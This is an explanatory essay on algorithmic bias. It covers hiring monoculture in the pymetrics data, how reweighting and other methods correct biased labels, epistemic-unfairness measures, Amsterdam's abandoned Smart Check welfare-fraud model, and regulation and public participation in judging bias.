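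Sterkenburg agrees that developers can't avoid value judgments but thinks some arguments for this are too quick. The assumptions that fill the gap between data and conclusion may be beliefs about the subject that developers hold to be true, rather than values. If nothing can ultimately justify learning from experience, as the philosopher David Hume argued, social values cannot justify it either.

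In Sterkenburg's example, Yann LeCun and colleagues built a program in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They designed it on the assumption that a shape worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere, a factual belief about images that helped the program generalise. They made other choices for practical reasons, such as using an error measure that kept the calculations manageable. The training digits came from mail passing through the Buffalo post office, and some of the program's failures involved handwriting styles missing from that data.

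Sterkenburg does not claim that algorithms are value-free or try to answer the argument about the risk of error. That argument is enough to support Johnson's conclusion about systems that decide how to treat people. Sterkenburg's distinction is still useful because people should challenge different choices in different ways. An engineer can test whether a belief about handwriting is true, but the claim that wrongful jailing is four times as bad as a missed hearing needs a justification that defendants and the public can dispute.

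### One vendor and 156 employers

A job applicant named Kyle Behm was repeatedly rejected, and eventually learned that all the companies he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Hedden and Raghavan take the story from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). Behm's case illustrates algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or vendor.

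Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied this with data from the vendor pymetrics on 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and processing speed. A model then either recommends them for the position or does not. On average, it does not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because employers rarely have time to look at those applicants.

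To build a model for a position, pymetrics uses game results from at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role as positive examples and results from random people in its database as negative ones. Applicants therefore score higher if they play like current staff. No manager judges the applicants at this stage, but earlier managers' choices determined who supplied the positive examples.

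American guidelines use a "four-fifths" rule to identify adverse impact, a difference between groups that may justify an investigation. A difference counts if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most-selected group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The first rate is 90% of the second, so pymetrics passes the rule.

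But the guidelines apply to each job separately. Suppose nine jobs each have a recommendation rate of 60% for both Black and white applicants, while a tenth has a rate of 60% for white applicants and 30% for Black applicants. If each job has the same number of Black applicants, their pooled rate is 57%, or 95% of the white rate, which hides the disparity in the tenth job.

When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.62% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.32% against Asian applicants. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. The figures are corrected for differences that would appear by chance across so many tests. If the affected groups had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320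 more from Asian applicants would have succeeded.

The company tries to remove racial gaps from every model, and nothing in the games openly refers to race. The result shows that a vendor can remove managers from the first round, test for bias and still have models with large racial gaps. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would do the job, so they could not establish whether those models are illegal or less accurate for some groups. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, so the study may have missed some positions with racial gaps.

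### Rejected everywhere

In the earlier table, an applicant from the marked-down group with a true score of 12 had a 63% chance of failing with any one evaluator. If ten employers used separate evaluators with independent errors, the applicant's chance of failing with all ten would be about 1%. If all ten used the same model and pass mark, that chance would be 100%.

The pymetrics data contain a milder version of this pattern. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from any of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. The researchers also used a more careful baseline that accounted for each position's own rejection rate, and again found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. Even among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation.

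Sharing a vendor is probably not the only reason some applicants are rejected by all four employers. Suppose half of all applicants are well suited to these jobs and have a 20% chance of rejection by each employer, while the other half have a 64% chance. The average rejection rate would be 42%, and 8.5% of applicants would be rejected by all four employers even if each judged independently. Since the study could not measure how well suited applicants were, it can't separate the effect of these differences from the effect of sharing a vendor.

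For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The fictional applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected if each decision were independent. The comparison is suggestive, but Kline's team designed the applications to be equally appealing, so they lacked the differences in quality that real applicants have.

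The way pymetrics handles the games is better evidence of a shared cause. It stores an applicant's results and reuses them for any application in the next 330 days. If someone plays badly because of a headache, those results count against them in every application they make through pymetrics during that period, whereas with separate interviews a bad day would affect only one. Different employers also sometimes used exactly the same model, although few people applied to two such employers.

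Because the models are programs, the researchers could also test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But when the simulated applicants applied only to the kinds of position that people like them had tried, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection from every position they applied to below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. No comparable experiment would be possible with hundreds of human recruiters, which further supports the argument that algorithms are easier to audit. However, the experiment depended on the company's agreement to share its data, and that access ended in December 2025.

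Buying models from different vendors may not prevent the problem. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten language models from different companies on invented applicants for 76 occupations. Each model chose which of two applicants to interview, and the researchers varied the race, gender and age that one applicant's profile suggested. They tested every model before and after the further training that teaches it to follow instructions and human preferences.

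That training made the models' decisions much more alike, apparently because they all got better at judging skills and qualifications. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. An employer would want the models to agree about who is better qualified, and with two people competing for each interview, perfect agreement would exclude about half of them. But the models also became 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, with eight of the ten shifting in that direction. After training, all ten models rejected between 12.2% and 21.7% of applicants, depending on the demographic group. Bone and colleagues attribute this inequality mainly to age.

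### The defence of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan argue that critics overstate the danger of employers sharing one algorithm. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether employers use one algorithm or 90. Rejection by one employer also doesn't mean rejection by all. Suppose two employers share a ranking that puts Ana first and Ben second. The first employer hires Ana and rejects Ben, and the second then hires Ben.

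They also argue that monoculture is not always more likely to shut out a whole group. A single algorithm biased against the group could leave all its members without jobs, but so could many different algorithms, even if none of them ranked the group last. Which system is worse depends on the algorithms' biases.

This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture must increase unemployment. It doesn't conflict with the pymetrics results, which concern who gets past the first screening, not who eventually finds work. Hedden and Raghavan think passing a screening has little value for someone who doesn't get the job. But who gets the jobs can change even if the number of jobs is fixed. In the example of the 2-point deduction, the employer fills the same number of places whether it uses evaluators or the model, but the marked-down group gets fewer of them when it uses the model.

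The deduction in that example is the same for everyone, but employers' prejudices vary. In Kline's experiment, applications with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to get a response on average, and the gap differed greatly between companies. An applicant who meets a prejudiced employer can try another. If every employer adopted a model trained on all their past decisions, the applicant would face the average prejudice at every company. Separate evaluators offer less protection when they share a prejudice, as those in the example do.

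The defence is also weakest outside hiring, in fields such as medicine and criminal justice, where the number of places isn't fixed in the same way. Refusing one patient an opioid prescription does not make one available to another, so a shared risk score such as NarxCare's can increase the total number of refusals. Hedden and Raghavan leave these fields to future research.

Replacing varied judges with one model can lose information. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, each employer had an imperfect estimate of every candidate's ability. Employers with independent estimates hired better people than employers who all shared one estimate. Employers who shared the average of all the independent estimates did best. Combining many judgments in one algorithm can therefore preserve their information, but someone has to collect those judgments first, and averaging them doesn't remove any bias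 they share.

The objection to shared algorithms that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns learning. An employer that always hires whoever looks best will not discover that it has underestimated someone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first few graduates hired from a good but unfamiliar college do badly through bad luck. If all employers share one record, there is a 10% chance that they all stop hiring from the college and never discover their mistake. With three employers keeping separate records, the chance that all three stop hiring from it is 0.1%. Hedden and Raghavan prove a general version of this result for choices that don't compete with each other. In simulations of hiring, they found that separate records had a similar advantage, unless the shared algorithm began with all the employers' information.

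A single algorithm can also explore deliberately by adding a bonus to the scores of candidates whose estimates are uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study by Li and colleagues that used interview and hiring data from a Fortune 500 company. An algorithm with such a bonus selected a more demographically diverse group than algorithms that picked the highest estimates, because the estimates for minority candidates were more uncertain. Employers may be reluctant to use one, since each would bear the losses from its own bad hires while other employers could benefit from what it learned.

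## What correction requires

People who try to correct an existing dataset can rarely find out which records are wrong, whereas an employer that hires someone with an uncertain score will later see whether the score was wrong. Suppose a lender's archive covers 100 past applicants from each of two groups, and loan officers recorded 50 people in Group A as creditworthy but only 30 in Group B. The officers may have underrated Group B, or fewer of its members may have been able to repay, perhaps because people in that group earn less.

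| If the officers were biased | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who were creditworthy | 50 | 50 |
| Share of them whom officers recorded as creditworthy | 100% | 60% |
| Entries in the archive saying "creditworthy" | 50 | 30 |

| If the groups really differed | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who were creditworthy | 50 | 30 |
| Share of them whom officers recorded as creditworthy | 100% | 100% |
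| Entries in the archive saying "creditworthy" | 50 | 30 |

The archive contains only the last row, which is the same in both tables. Group B's rate of 0.30 could be 0.50 × 0.60 or 0.30 × 1.00. It could also be 0.40 × 0.75, a mixture of bias and real difference. Adding more applicants or features would not separate the two factors, because each type of applicant has its own two unknown factors and only one recorded rate.

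A wrong guess in either direction does harm. If the officers were biased and the lender trusts the archive, 20 creditworthy people look like bad risks. If the groups really differed and the lender raises Group B's figures anyway, it will lend to people who can't repay.

Testing a model for fairness on the same biased labels can make it look fairer as it becomes less fair. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect". The researchers corrupted labels on purpose, so they knew the true gap in a model's performance between groups. On a collection of celebrity photographs, raising corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

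### Trusting the data or assuming equality

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker cares about (the construct space) from the measurements available (the observed space). For example, a college may care about perseverance but have only a questionnaire score. Since nobody can observe the construct space, any guarantee of fairness has to rest on an assumption about it.

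One assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that the measurements describe people accurately apart from small errors. If so, a rule that treats people with similar records alike also treats similar people alike. The other is "we're all equal", meaning that the groups hardly differ in the qualities that matter, so a large gap in the records must come from the measurement. Under that assumption, a rule that gives the groups similar outcomes does not discriminate. If the assumption is false, that rule disadvantages the group that really does better.

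The right assumption depends partly on what the college chooses to reward, and no measurement can settle that choice. The effects of a bad school are a real difference between applicants if the college wants to reward achievement at the time of application, but a distortion if it wants to reward the potential they were born with.

The two assumptions are extremes, and Friedler and colleagues accept that biased measurement can exaggerate a real difference. They say people who suspect bias often assume equality anyway, because they know so little about the construct space. Sometimes researchers can use evidence instead of assuming equality, as in the Oakland study, where the drug-use survey gave them grounds for treating the groups as similar.

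### What reweighting assumes

Developers who believe that labels are biased can change how much each past case counts in training. With a weight *w*ᵢ for each case, the model minimises

Σ *w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ))²

so a case with a weight of 2 counts as though it appeared twice. The labels themselves stay as they were. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, consider this an advantage, because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

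Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that under certain conditions reweighting leads a model to the rule it would have learned from unbiased data. They assume that the best possible rule accepts the same share of both groups and is equally accurate for both. They also assume that mislabelling is random, so that every positive case in the disadvantaged group has the same chance *ν* of a wrong negative label. The correct weight for that group's remaining positive labels is then

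*Z* = [1 − *p*(1 − *ν*)] / [(1 − *ν*)(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the share of positive labels in the other group. For the biased officers, *p* = 0.5 and *ν* = 0.4, so *Z* is about 2.33. Group B's 30 positive entries then carry as much weight as its 70 negative ones, which restores the even split found in Group A.

Now suppose that half the applicants in each group have strong files and half have weak ones, and that 80% of those with strong files and 20% of those with weak files are creditworthy.

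| Group B | Creditworthy | Recorded as creditworthy | Model's estimate after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong files | 80% | 48% | 68% |
| Weak files | 20% | 12% | 24% |

A lender that accepts anyone with at least an even chance of repaying would reject all of Group B on the recorded figures. After reweighting, it would correctly accept the strong files and reject the weak ones, although the estimates would still be inaccurate. But if the groups really differed and 48% and 12% were the true rates, the lender would calculate the same weights. It would then accept Group B's strong files even though most of those applicants could not repay.

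Reweighting can also fail when the groups are equally qualified but two kinds of bias combine. In an example from Blum and Stangl, scaled to 400 people, a quarter of the disadvantaged group is qualified. Half of these 100 people get a negative label, and two-thirds of the 300 unqualified people never enter the data. That leaves 50 positive and 150 negative labels. A quarter of the labels are positive, as in the other group, so the data appear to need no correction. But half of the disadvantaged group's qualified people have the wrong label, and with slightly more bias the model would reject all 100 of them.

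A constraint called equal opportunity still works in that case if the advantaged group is large enough and the outcomes are predictable enough. It requires the model to accept the same share of positively labelled people in each group. In the lending example, accepting only strong files means accepting 80% of the people recorded as creditworthy in both groups, because random mislabelling removes the same proportion of strong and weak files from those records. Under this constraint, a model that rejected everyone in Group B would also have to reject everyone in Group A, which would cause many errors. A stricter constraint, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates. It fails here because each mislabelled person the right rule accepts from Group B appears in the data as a false positive.

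These proofs don't cover officers who distrust only some members of a group, such as its self-employed members. Blum and Stangl also concede that the assumption of equal rates of qualification may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend it where evidence supports it, such as for offences that two groups commit about equally often but for which police arrest one group more.

Jiang and Nachum make a different assumption about the people who did the labelling. They suppose that the true labels satisfy a fairness condition chosen by the developer, and that the recorded labels are as close to the truth as the labellers' bias allowed. If the condition is equal positive rates and the two groups are the same size, their formula becomes

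true odds in Group B = recorded odds × e^*λ*

true odds in Group A = recorded odds × e^(−*λ*)

The developer finds *λ* by training a model, checking whether the rates are equal, adjusting the weights and training again. With group membership as the only feature, this method would lead the lender to conclude that about 40% of each group was creditworthy, whereas Blum and Stangl's assumptions give 50%. The archive is consistent with both figures. Both methods assume the groups are equal, but Blum and Stangl treat Group A's labels as correct, while Jiang and Nachum's formula implies that the officers were too generous to Group A as well as too harsh on Group B.

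### Writing the assumption down

Some recent tools make developers state how they think the bias arose. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, have them write it as a short program. One rule might state that officers reject 10% of the people in poor neighbourhoods who could repay a loan. A neural network estimates the probability *h*(*x*) that an applicant is creditworthy, and the program converts it into a prediction of the recorded label:

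P(recorded as creditworthy | *x*) = *h*(*x*)(1 − *n*) + (1 − *h*(*x*))*m*

Here *n* is the chance of a wrong negative label and *m* the chance of a wrong positive one. Training compares this prediction with the archive, so *h*(*x*) itself can move towards the truth. With *n* = 0.4 and *m* = 0, a recorded rate of 48% gives *h*(*x*) = 80%, which is correct for the strong files.

If the developers also estimated *n* during training, *n* = 0 and *h* = 48% would fit the data equally well. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore take the bias rates from background knowledge or estimate them from a small sample with both biased and unbiased labels. In their simulations, small errors in these rates did little harm.

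They also tested the method on data about 856 students. In an earlier study, researchers had primed annotators to be biased against male students, then asked them to predict which students would pass an exam. The new method predicted the real exam results better than other ways of reducing bias did. The other methods looked better when judged by the annotators' predictions, so a developer without the exam results would have chosen the wrong method.

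When no unbiased sample exists, developers can calculate a range of possible values. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) presents a tool that takes an assumed limit on the bias and returns the highest and lowest values a fairness measure could have. In the lending example, if officers mislabelled at most 40% of Group B's creditworthy applicants, the true share is between 30% and 50%. A range is less satisfying than a single number, but it shows how much a conclusion depends on the assumption.

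Other corrections depend less on estimating a rate of bias. Developers can train a model to predict illness or reported pain instead of cost, restrict a model to features on an agreed rubric (as Isley and colleagues did), or keep annotators' disagreements in the data. Someone still has to judge which target, features or annotators to trust.

### A measure of lost credibility

Ordinary fairness measures compare error rates or outcomes between groups. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose measuring what people lose as knowers. For testimonial injustice, their measure is

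deficit = |*r* − *c*|

where *r* is a speaker's reliability and *c* the credibility that others give them. In the complaints office, southern complainants had a reliability of 0.8 and a credibility of 0.5, so their deficit was 0.3.

They then describe how such quantities are spread across people by using inequality measures from economics. One is the Gini index,

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*ν*ᵢ − *ν*ⱼ| / (2*N*²*ν̄*)

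where *ν*ᵢ is the quantity for person *i*, *ν̄* is its average and *N* is the number of people. If five people each have a deficit of 0.2, *G* is 0. If one has a deficit of 1 and the others have none, the average is the same but *G* is 0.8. An auditor could therefore distinguish mild doubt about everyone from complete disbelief of one person. Repeating the measurement would show whether a social network gradually concentrates authority in a few users, even if it promotes men's and women's posts at equal rates each day.

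The index is also 0 when nobody believes anyone, so it needs careful reading. The deficit formula ignores the sign, so believing someone too much gives the same number as believing them too little. Quaresmini and colleagues leave credibility excess to future work and accept that no such number fully measures the wrong. Finding *r* is the bigger problem, because an office with the evidence to calculate it could already correct its labels.

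### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications the city should investigate. City officials knew about earlier Dutch failures. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using an algorithm, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story produced with MIT Technology Review, describes how the city tried to do better. It consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. All three approved, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not.

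The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The model used 15 features, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

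Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* audits the model using totals that the city calculated for the journalists, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The table compares the original model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
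| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not have been flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the last measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

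To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Among cases labelled investigation worthy, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This removed most of the gap by nationality on the city's chosen measure. However, it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, did even worse relative to them.

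The city then ran a live pilot in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

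Problem cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants, so the threshold was set too low, which explains the extra investigations. The reversal is harder to explain, though part of it could be chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, with 15% of the men wrongly flagged, a gap of 22% would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The weights may also have suited the earlier applications but not the new ones.

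The city never established what had caused the original bias. When it checked its caseworkers' screening, they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the first model's pattern, so the model hadn't simply copied their current habits. Reweighting evened out a gap in the results without anyone knowing which labels were wrong, so there was little reason to expect the correction to hold for new applicants. The checks also depended on investigators' opinions of what deserved investigation, which may have been biased too.

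In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm that showed such bias. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they were biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". Amsterdam did find the model's bias before using it on everyone, whereas Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports it had never run code to check whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

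### Who decides what counts as distortion

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and take appropriate measures against them. The data must also be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. These duties cover many systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits. They were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027.

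Ceccon and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify how to examine data for bias or how much effort is enough. They propose a "Data Bias Profile", a set of measures that developers can calculate without outside information. A lender could use such a profile to detect the gap between 50 and 30, or to find features that reveal group membership, but not to determine whether the officers were biased. A company could therefore examine its data thoroughly and still not know whether to change anything.

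In the United States, President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, treats some corrections as distortions. It directs federal agencies to buy only truth-seeking, ideologically neutral language models, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that can distort their output. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, a factual error that anyone can check. The order also objects to models that incorporate concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It is much harder to check whether those concepts distort an answer, because that depends on whether they help explain the facts.

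The European rules concern data for high-risk systems and the American order concerns language models that agencies buy, so a company could be subject to both without contradiction. But they rest on different ideas of bias, and philosophers disagree about this too. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm lends less often to an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after adjustment for income, assets, education and credit history, but discrimination has left members of the minority with less of these. Some people would call the algorithm unbiased because it predicts repayment accurately, while others would call it biased because it adds to an unjust inequality.

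In a purely statistical sense, an algorithm is biased if it is more accurate for some groups than for others. The paper argues that in public debate, calling an algorithm biased nearly always also implies that someone ought to fix it. It argues that people may impose such a demand on others only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. In the paper's view, most accounts of algorithmic bias fail this test because they presuppose egalitarian ideas of justice. The paper proposes calling an algorithm biased only when it is publicly justifiable that using it would wrongfully cause or worsen unjust inequalities.

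This standard favours whoever already runs the system. The bank, too, imposes its decisions on people who may reasonably disagree, without having to convince everyone first. The argument is also weaker for false records than for the bank's accurate ones. If an officer records a creditworthy person as a bad risk, the entry is wrong on any theory of justice. Much of the distortion in policing, medical and annotation data is of this kind. People can agree that such records are false while disagreeing about how much an institution should do for those whose disadvantages are real.

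### Evidence from the people affected

People who know a record about them is wrong can supply some of the evidence missing from the data. Amsterdam's Participation Council first heard about Smart Check in the autumn of 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age and others that might introduce bias. But after six months the council withdrew, and in March 2022 it asked the city to end the experiment.

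Anke van der Vliet, a council member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, told the reporters that the council had always said the existing process was discriminatory. The city measured that process only when it needed a baseline for the model, and found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men. The council was right on this point years before the city had a model, and listening to it could have given the city a reason to audit its caseworkers first.

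The council also argued that the model was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, most flags would be wrong even if the model were fairly accurate, as with the opioid scores. If it caught 80% of fraudulent applications and flagged 10% of the rest, only about one flagged application in five would be fraudulent. Smart Check looked for errors of any kind, so its flags could be right more often than that. Still, the public and its representatives should decide whether finding one fraudulent applicant justifies investigating four others. The city told its elected councillors about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

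Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed, and thought there was too much emotion in the group. Fifteen people also can't represent all of Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, and careful consultation does not guarantee good categories, as HeartMob's users found. Participation also takes time, and a city that wants welfare recipients' evidence should pay them for it. Quaresmini and colleagues' list of injustices includes epistemic exploitation, in which marginalised people have to do unpaid work explaining their situation to others.

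Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, wants participation to go further. Lockwood argues that all knowledge comes from some standpoint, so developers should stop trying to remove bias and instead bring more perspectives into a system and let people contest them. One of Lockwood's examples is the algorithm that predicted British students' exam grades during the pandemic. It marked down students from poorer schools, and officials admitted the problem only after widespread protests. The example supports giving people a way to object, but it doesn't support giving up on accuracy, because the students were complaining that the grades were wrong.

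Affected people may also question a system's purpose, which a test of its accuracy does not assess. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, similarly suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud than to detect it.

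There is little evidence that participation makes models more accurate or fairer. In Amsterdam, it changed the list of variables, but nobody compared the resulting model with one built without the council's advice. A city could test this cheaply. Before a pilot, it could ask welfare recipients and its own data scientists to predict which groups the model would wrongly flag, then have independent investigators check a random sample of applications, including ones the model had not flagged.
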